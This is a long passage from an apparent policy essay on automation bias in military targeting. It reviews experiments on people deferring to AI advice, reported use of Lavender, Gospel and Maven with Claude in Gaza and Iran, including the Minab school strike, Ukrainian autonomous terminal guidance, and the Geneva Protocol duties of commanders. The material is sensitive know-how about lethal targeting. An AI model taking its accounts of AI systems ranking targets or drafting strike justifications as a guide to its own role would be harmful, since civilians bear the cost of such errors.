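In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked civilians to imagine flying an armed drone and, to make the stakes feel higher, reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it had warned participants that it could be wrong.

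| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment, online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Online participants did worse than chance when the robot contradicted them. A humanlike appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanoid disagreed aloud and 65.1% when a plain machine displayed its opinion as text. They were less willing to reverse an answer if they had first identified the target as civilian, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

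Siding with a machine makes sense if it is right more often than the person it advises. Online participants rated the robot's ability at this task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. If those ratings were accurate, they should have deferred. Their mistake was to rate the robot so highly without evidence, since nobody told them which earlier answers had been correct. Commanders can be in the same position, because they may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether a truck held rockets.

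Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real targeting. Participants had to rely on their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second, whereas an officer can often look at the image again or send another drone. The reversal rates therefore show how people decide when they have almost no information besides the machine's advice.

### Tired operators at sea

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty participants who had trained for the real job. The participants searched simulated sonar scans of the ocean floor for threats, in four sessions over more than 24 hours without sleep. They did one session without help, while still alert. In the other three, software circled possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each circle.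 Some circles were false alarms, and the software missed some real targets.

With the software, the participants' accuracy held steady as they grew tired. But their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less, although it performed the same throughout. Navies use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected threat. A tired operator may therefore find as many threats as before but give poorer guidance on which are real.

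The experiment cannot show that the software protected people from the effects of fatigue, because nobody did a late session without it. Smith and colleagues also had to keep the software's error rates secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much trust it deserved.

### Faster plans and better plans

The US Air Force has tested AI on planning in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams build tools in about two weeks, and serving personnel use them on simulated problems. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Air Force reported that AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment, with no more mistakes than people made.

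In the second test, held in summer 2025, human staff and AI tools matched aircraft and weapons to targets. The AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in about 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the project, said that some of the AI plans would not have worked. He gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer could easily miss that error in a plan that otherwise looked sensible.

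The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, is more positive. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. It also reports that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. Both accounts can be true, since human staff also make unworkable plans.

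Producing more plans also creates more work for whoever checks them. Two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of every 300 would be invalid, and an officer who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours per problem to find them.

Quality improved in the third experiment, held in September 2025 with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that AI tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

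Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, and people forgot or misremembered much of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all this material so its software could use it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and producing such plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle planning.

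Henley explains that the simulations also did not fully include weather. Staff added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had learned to account for cloud.

A larger exercise in May 2026 combined several tools. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one captain says his team completed five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions and more viable options (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). The reports give no percentage for plan quality. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), which covers the most recent run, mentions data on the operators' workload but gives no figures for speed or quality.

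These experiments show that AI can now write some kinds of plan much faster than people, and sometimes better. They are much weaker evidence that people will catch the wrong plans. Claude said that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure the plans are viable, but the published results do not include the number of bad AI plans the officers caught.

### Rejecting good advice

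Careful reviewers can also do harm. Suppose a tool writes 100 plans, of which 97 would work, and an officer judges any plan correctly 80% of the time. On average, the officer will reject 2.4 of the three bad plans and 19.4 of the good ones. That is acceptable if another good plan is ready and a bad one would kill an aircrew, but not if rejecting a plan means missing the only chance to protect a convoy.

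Rejecting correct information from a machine can kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

It is harder to say how common this error is. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so the cadets' figure would mean that they rejected nearly nine out of ten pieces of good advice. More likely, the figure includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

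Earlier research gives a better idea of what causes aversion. Smith and colleagues describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms lead operators to stop responding to real ones. They also cite an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which participants trusted an aid less after it missed targets that people found easy to see, even when it performed perfectly on the difficult ones. Yet a machine's help is most useful in difficult cases. A commander who has seen software mistake a tractor for a tank may later ignore it when it finds a tank that nobody else can see.

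### Explanations, confidence scores and deciding first

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help people spot bad advice, as designers often hope, using tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti similarly warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They report that designs that make users check the output for themselves work best.

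An explanation helps only if it contains something the user can check. An analyst can look up whether a truck visited the launch site at 2 a.m., but an explanation that the truck "matches the profile of a launcher" adds almost nothing to a score.

Confidence scores have a somewhat better record. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing an AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but that this alone did not improve their decisions. People also need to know something the AI does not, or they cannot correct it when its confidence is low. A score can also be misleading. In the invented bakery strike, the truck's score was misleading because the software was less reliable in towns than in open country.

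The more promising designs make people think before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which this "cognitive forcing" reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. One form makes users wait for the advice, and another shows it only when they ask. The study also found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Officers might well complain about them too, and a busy headquarters could switch them off.

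A related idea is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a series of face-matching experiments, found that performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong. There is some evidence that deciding first reduces this problem, but the paper describes it as preliminary. Holbrook's participants in the robot experiments all committed to an answer first and still reversed most of the answers that the robot disputed, which is a reason for caution. A first answer protects people only if they have good grounds for it, though it does at least leave a record of what the officer thought before seeing the machine's advice.

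### Why people give way

The best-supported explanation is that people believe the machine is more capable than they are. In both of Holbrook's experiments, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed more of their answers. Participants also reversed more often when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who reversed had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers.

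Anchoring is a different mechanism, in which people who see a number or an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. An analyst who opens a file titled "Launcher 4" may look for signs of a launcher and pay less attention to the sacks of flour. The aircraft and robot experiments cannot show this, because everyone in them answered before seeing the advice. A direct test has to compare people who see the advice before answering with people who answer first. The studies behind the "decide first" proposal come closest to this, but they used civilian tasks.

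*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* tested time pressure directly and found the effect stated in its title. Its results also show why relying on a machine can be sensible. Across 10,062 trials, people were right in about 65% of their initial decisions and 79% of their final ones. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and better-hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

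Fear of blame is plausible and much less well tested. Suppose an officer disagrees with the software and thinks it has a probability q of being right. Let F be the blame for following it and being wrong, and V the blame for overruling it and being wrong. An officer who cares only about blame will overrule the software when

qV < (1 − q)F, or q < F/(F + V)

If wrongly following the software and wrongly overruling it bring equal blame, the officer overrules it whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overruling it brings four times as much blame, the officer does so only when the chance that the software is wrong is above 80%. An officer who thinks that chance is 70% will therefore follow the software. The officer would have judged the evidence correctly and acted against it, so this would not be automation bias in the usual sense.

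Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, which might make an officer reluctant to approve a doubtful strike. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which an AI played a small, moderate or large part. They rated the human's responsibility at 5.56, 4.44 and 3.87 out of 7 respectively. Sharing a decision with a machine may therefore protect a person from blame. But the participants were judging a story about someone else, and the study did not test whether fear of blame stops people from overruling a machine. Testing that would require participants who expect to be punished for their mistakes.

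### From civilians to officers in combat

Experts do not always resist bad advice better than beginners. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, one study of mammograms suggested that less experienced radiologists followed an AI's recommendations more often. But in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Long experience with a reliable system may teach people that they seldom need to check it.

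High stakes could make people more or less likely to accept a machine's advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* points out that study participants with nothing to lose may accept advice because checking it is not worth the effort, so officers might be more careful. But Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stressful and demanding situations increase trust in machines. Combat adds fatigue, noise and superiors who want an answer, and it can leave very little time, as in the brief target reviews reported from Gaza.

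The exact percentages from these experiments therefore should not be used to estimate how officers will behave. The broad pattern is more likely to apply to officers, because it appears in several tasks and has an obvious cause. People defer most when they are unsure, when they think the machine is good, and when they cannot check its advice. A commander with a six-minute countdown and one file may meet all three conditions, whatever her training. She may meet none of them if she has an hour, a second drone and a competent analyst to argue with.

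The aircraft and robot experiments did not depend on a particular AI model, because the researchers scripted the advice and people reacted to what they believed about it. The findings are not outdated in that respect, but they may not hold for the AI models of 2026. The advice in the experiments was usually a single word or a short phrase, whereas current models can write a detailed case for a strike and answer an officer's objections. Those answers could expose a weak assumption, or they could be fluent but wrong and remove a justified doubt. None of the experiments described here measured how often officers approve bad strikes on the advice of such a model.

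Newer models are right more often, which may make their remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose an older tool is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, so 5% get through. A newer tool is wrong in 2% of cases, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch only a tenth of its errors, so 1.8% get through. The army is better off with the newer tool, but human review now prevents one mistake in every 500 cases, down from 25.

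## What have recent wars shown?

Experimenters can control the advice people receive, but they cannot recreate a wartime headquarters with thousands of targets to approve. Reports from real wars provide some of the missing evidence, though they are harder to check because armies classify their records and most insiders who talk to journalists do so anonymously. In Gaza and Iran, the disputed systems helped people choose targets, while in Ukraine, software has controlled the last seconds of some attacks.

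### Gaza: a hundred targets a day

The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to produce targets quickly. Most of what outsiders know about its use comes from investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, published in 2023 and 2024. By their account, Gospel recommends buildings to target, Lavender marks individual people as suspected militants, and a system called Where's Daddy alerts the army when a marked person enters the family home.

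The best-known figure is a rise in the number of targets the Israeli military produced, from 50 a year to 100 a day. Amoroso and colleagues attribute it to unnamed members of the military's targeting division, but Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said much the same on the record in a 2023 interview. He was describing the 2021 war in Gaza, not the present one. The figure does not show how many of the targets were correct.

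The more serious claims come from anonymous sources. One compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, just to make sure the target was male. That check would not catch the mistake if the software had marked a man with no connection to Hamas.

Sources also told the magazines that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army's own check of a sample found it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender marked about 3,700 people wrongly. Nobody outside the military knows how many of those people the army attacked.

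In a statement that the *Guardian* published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The statement gave no review times or error rates. It contradicts the magazines' account of what Lavender does, but not necessarily their account of how long reviews took. Officers could break the rule requiring independent examination, or they could comply with it and still spend only 20 seconds on a target.

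Amoroso and colleagues argue that superiors created the time pressure in Gaza, and they call this an induced scarcity of time. According to the sources, commanders expected people to keep up with the software and rewarded those who approved more targets. Amoroso and colleagues contrast this with a nuclear alert, in which leaders have less than 30 minutes because that is how long a missile typically takes to arrive.

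Some arithmetic supports them. Twenty officers working eight hours a day could spend ten minutes reviewing each of 37,000 people in about 39 days, and forty officers could do it in under three weeks. There isn't time for this when a rocket crew is about to fire, but there probably is for most people on a list of suspected members.

They also suggest why a reviewer might not resist the pressure. Officers may fear being blamed for overruling the software, and junior staff may copy superiors who approve recommendations without scrutiny. Reviewers also have the list in front of them but would have to think of any alternative themselves. These explanations are plausible, but no one has tested them on the Israeli officers concerned, and the account of those officers' working conditions depends on a few anonymous sources.

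### Iran: what Maven and Claude did

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

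Maven, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one program. Staff can use it to go from a possible target to a strike plan in minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). He also said people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

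Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven does. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more limited role, scanning and summarising documents. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. These descriptions overlap, since a model that summarises intelligence can influence which sites an analyst looks at. The Pentagon has published nothing that shows what Claude did for any particular target.

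### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, on land that had once been part of the base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings, and the school had its own website.

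Public evidence strongly suggests that the United States carried out the strike. Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door on the same day, and munitions experts thought that photographed fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. Just Security notes that no other country in the war is known to operate these missiles. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the missile hit its assigned target, and the mistake was in choosing that target.

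Officials have explained that mistake only anonymously. The military's main target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the database, and targeting staff used images that were seven years old. The New York Times suggests the error went uncorrected partly because US military intelligence had paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy. The US had a similar problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some of its target data was 10 or 20 years old.

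Someone could still have caught the error. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the Minab site, although the rules did not require such a review.

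According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, officials said that the misclassified site was entered into Maven with other possible targets and was among those Maven recommended for the first day. They also said that some staff relied too much on the software and expected it to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

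NDTV's headline overstates this evidence. People had misclassified the site years earlier, and no published evidence shows that an AI system mistook the school for a base or decided to attack it. Maven may have sped the error through the process, and staff may have skipped a check because they trusted Maven too much. Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI in March, and Bloomberg's later reporting is compatible with that, since relying too much on software is also a human mistake.

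### Counting the dead

The published death tolls differ, partly because some are early and partly because journalists report the same Iranian count in different ways.

| Count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Press count, 11 March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Minab's prosecutor, early April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen reports it | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, as Gulf News reports it | 168 | Most |
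| Bloomberg, October | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The March figure appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. The two versions of the state media count cannot both be right, and one may mistakenly give the total as the number of children.

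The UN mission's figures fit the prosecutor's. The mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two strikes, 22 of them in the city of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. But it may have used the prosecutor's count, so the match may not be independent confirmation.

### An investigation without a published report

Within a week of the strike, an initial military review indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. An officer from outside Central Command then led a separate investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command has held it since. By early July, nobody had ordered the full review of satellite images and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. One US official told Cohen that the separate investigation had replaced this review, and that failures going back years had caused the delay.

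President Trump conceded in July that old intelligence might have caused the strike, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI to be contributing causes. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. Publicly, the Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing.

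The elections took place on 3 November. Officials had still not named the causes on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news summary that draws on The Atlantic. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Neither question has a public answer, and the missing report is the most likely place to find one.

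In the meantime, five outside experts testified before the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). No witness represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was unlikely to explain how the Minab strike came about.

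### Would more automated checking have helped?

Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that more AI could help prevent targeting errors, the opposite of the lesson many critics draw. AI could, for example, compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. The Minab school would have been easy to identify this way. Albergotti notes that an internet search could have revealed it and that it appeared in Iranian business listings. The military also had software that detects changes between satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly changed Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed.

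Such a check would still need people to act on it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and that the software flags nine of them, along with 99 of the 990 correct targets. Examining all 108 flags at half an hour each would take 54 hours. Ten specialists could finish in less than a day, but one would need more than a working week.

Commanders could also ignore the flags. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that the Pentagon's target-development platform already contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the school. If that is right, the software already did part of what the experts want. An extra warning would have saved the school only if it had blocked the strike until a named person cleared it and that person had been free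 to take the time.

### Ukraine: drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, software helps guide small attack drones to targets that a person has already found. Pilots steer the drones by live video sent over a radio link, which both sides try to jam. The link can also fail when a drone drops behind trees or buildings, often just before impact. Ukrainian companies have therefore added software for the final approach. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows its shape from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, even if the link is lost.

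In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation could raise the success rate of drone attacks from between 10% and 20% to around 70% or 80%. An army that needs almost seven drones per hit on average at a 15% success rate would need fewer than two at 75%.

The pilot still chooses the target but may lose the power to change that decision. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 25 seconds to reach a vehicle 500 metres away. If the vehicle's crew climbs out with raised hands during that time, the pilot can turn the drone away only if the link still works. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell either, but a shell does not follow a moving vehicle. The drone's tracking software does, and it may switch to a similar vehicle if smoke hides the original. Under the US categories, such a drone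 would normally count as semi-autonomous because a person selected its target.

Letting drones search for their own targets would be a much bigger step, and the evidence that it has happened is weaker. Saker, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without a human operator. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could find and select targets by itself. Neither source is disinterested, since Saker sells drones and Ukraine is at war with Russia, and neither claim establishes how often such attacks happen.

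Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. That is a practical reason to keep people involved, though better software may remove it. Ukraine and Russia already avoid radio jamming without more autonomy by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. The pilot can see the target and turn away until the last moment, but the cable can snag or break, and it limits how far the drone can fly.

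### Who set the pace, and who could say no?

The enemy largely sets the pace for a Ukrainian pilot, who may lose the link or the target within seconds, whereas the United States chose the date of its first strikes on Iran. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan, especially in an operation launched by choice. Her point applies strongly to Minab, because the school was at a fixed site that had been on file for years. Waiting might have lost the attackers the advantage of surprise elsewhere, but they could have left one doubtful site off the first day's list. If the anonymous accounts from Gaza are accurate, much of the hurry there was also a choice.

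The Ukrainian drone acts more independently than Maven or Lavender, yet its pilot may have the best view of what the weapon will hit. The pilot sees the vehicle on live video while the link works. A reviewer in Gaza reportedly had 20 seconds to check a name that software had marked, and American commanders had a label that was years out of date. A weapon's degree of autonomy is therefore a poor guide to how much its users know about a target. The pilot's view is narrow, though, and may not show a family sheltering behind the vehicle.

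All three armies gave someone the formal authority to refuse. The Israeli reviewers could reject a name, but their superiors reportedly rewarded them for approving more. American commanders could have held back every target that carried a warning about old data, but this would have shortened the list on a day when their leaders wanted a long one. Armies can make refusal easier in such cases without new technology, by adding reviewers or by making a warning stop a strike until someone has checked it. The Ukrainian pilot's power to refuse depends on equipment, either a control cable that jamming cannot disrupt or software that turns the drone away when it can no longer reliably identify what it is following.

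## What does existing law demand of commanders who use AI?

An officer who has the power to refuse a strike sometimes has a legal duty to refuse it. Most of these duties come from the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I, which more than 170 states have joined. The United States and Israel have not, but its core rules on attacks bind them as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The drafters did not have AI in mind, so lawyers must work out what each duty means for a commander who relies on AI.

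### Reviewing the system before anyone uses it

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Some of the states that negotiated the treaty wanted an international body to do this, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, but the idea won little support and reviews were left to each state. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them. The United States and Israel are among them, although the United States says it does so as a matter of policy, not because customary law requires it.

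Software that only advises people may still need a legal review. Lawyers usually define a "means" of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan concludes that Lavender and Gospel meet this definition because they help find targets, even though people make the final decisions. A program that only maps terrain would not meet it. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and software counts as part of a weapon system only if it is integral to it. Buchan treats all of Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain leads from detecting a rocket to firing at it. A program that produces a list of targets for an analyst breaks that chain, so it could go unreviewed under the American approach, though it may affect who dies more than the choice of bomb does.

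AI is also harder to review than a rifle. Buchan explains that if nobody can say how a piece of software works, its success at telling soldiers from civilians in tests may have been luck. An enemy could also alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military vehicle. If technical experts cannot settle such doubts, reviewers may limit the system to defensive tasks or predictable surroundings, require direct human control, or reject it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it and are now testing it on the battlefield.

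Software also changes after its legal review. Buchan thinks only a material change requires a new review. Letting a defensive cyber program attack enemy networks would require one, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. It is hard to tell in advance which changes to an AI system are material. In Li and colleagues' tests, compressing a small model to save memory made its plans far less likely to comply with the law. A sensible compromise would be to repeat the tests after every update and reopen the legal review if the results get worse.

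The most useful part of a review for a commander is its list of conditions. Buchan imagines an armed robot vehicle that recognises civilians reliably at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less reliably otherwise. The reviewer can turn those findings into a checklist for whoever deploys the vehicle. In the hypothetical bakery strike, a reviewer who saw the software's poor record in towns could have required a second source for any attack there. The warning would then have appeared in the commander's orders as well as in a manual.

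### Is the target lawful?

The rule of distinction also covers cases of doubt. Article 50 requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 adds a similar presumption for places such as homes and schools.

Neither article sets a threshold for doubt. Analysts once expressed doubt in words, but software expresses it as a number, and a score of 0.87 seems to imply a 13% chance of error. If any doubt protected a target, armies could attack almost nothing, and states do not read the rule that way. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

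Buchan contrasts two soldiers who fire into a wood after hearing movement. The first knows nothing more, so her attack is probably indiscriminate. The second is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from that wood, so her attack probably is not indiscriminate. Like that intelligence, advice from an AI system can make an attack lawful, but only if the commander has grounds to trust the source.

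Amoroso and colleagues argue that Israel broke the rules on distinction and proportionality by using systems it reportedly knew to be wrong in about 10% of cases, since it was then virtually certain to attack people who were not lawful targets. That argument goes too far as a general rule. If a 10% error rate were unlawful in itself, an army whose analysts were wrong 12% of the time could not lawfully switch to the software, even though switching would kill fewer civilians. Their argument that such a practice violates the duty to take precautions is much stronger, because the reported 20-second checks would have caught few of the errors.

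### Is the expected harm excessive?

Under Article 51(5)(b), an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the commander could expect before the attack. If she reasonably expected two civilian deaths and the bomb killed eleven civilians, the higher death toll alone does not put her in breach.

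When a commander uses AI, much of what she expects about civilian harm comes from software. She may use the software's estimate, but if she has any reason to doubt it, she has to ask what it is based on. For example, she has reason to doubt an estimate based on a pre-war census if the town is now full of displaced families. She also needs to know what military advantage the strike would bring. The advantage must be "concrete and direct", so a recommendation that gives only a higher chance of winning is not enough. If there is a 70% chance that a truck is a launcher, the advantage she can anticipate from striking it is smaller than if she were sure.

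### Precautions and the duty to cancel

Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* treats this as one of the few places where the law of war clearly implies a human decision-maker. Planners and decision-makers must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one where they expect an attack to endanger civilians least.

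"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so better software can raise the standard commanders must meet. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes prosecutor said that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) notes that supporters of military AI promise better compliance with the law. An army that makes this promise will find it hard to justify not using its software for checks such as comparing an old satellite image with a new one.

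Time is also part of the circumstances, and an officer with 45 seconds per target cannot verify much. But whoever set that pace also planned the attacks. If the military situation did not require such speed, the precautions that a slower pace would have allowed were feasible, and the officer's superiors failed to take them.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. When a weapon has lost its radio link, nothing it detects can become apparent to a person. The duty is better read as forbidding a commander to launch an attack if the facts are likely to change before it ends and nobody could then stop it, because a literal reading would let her escape the duty by sending out weapons she cannot watch. A drone that loses contact for its last 25 seconds would often pass this test. One that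 searches a district for targets for a week would pass only if it could detect the changes that matter and break off the attack itself.

### When is it reasonable to rely on the machine?

Courts judge many of these decisions by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done. The standard draws heavily on the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops destroyed homes and other property across northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly thought Soviet forces were close behind. A US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge in 1948 because it judged his decision on the facts as they had appeared to him.

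The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later stated the test more objectively in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. By this test, a commander who honestly trusts her software must still have made reasonable use of the information available to her, including any about the software's mistakes.

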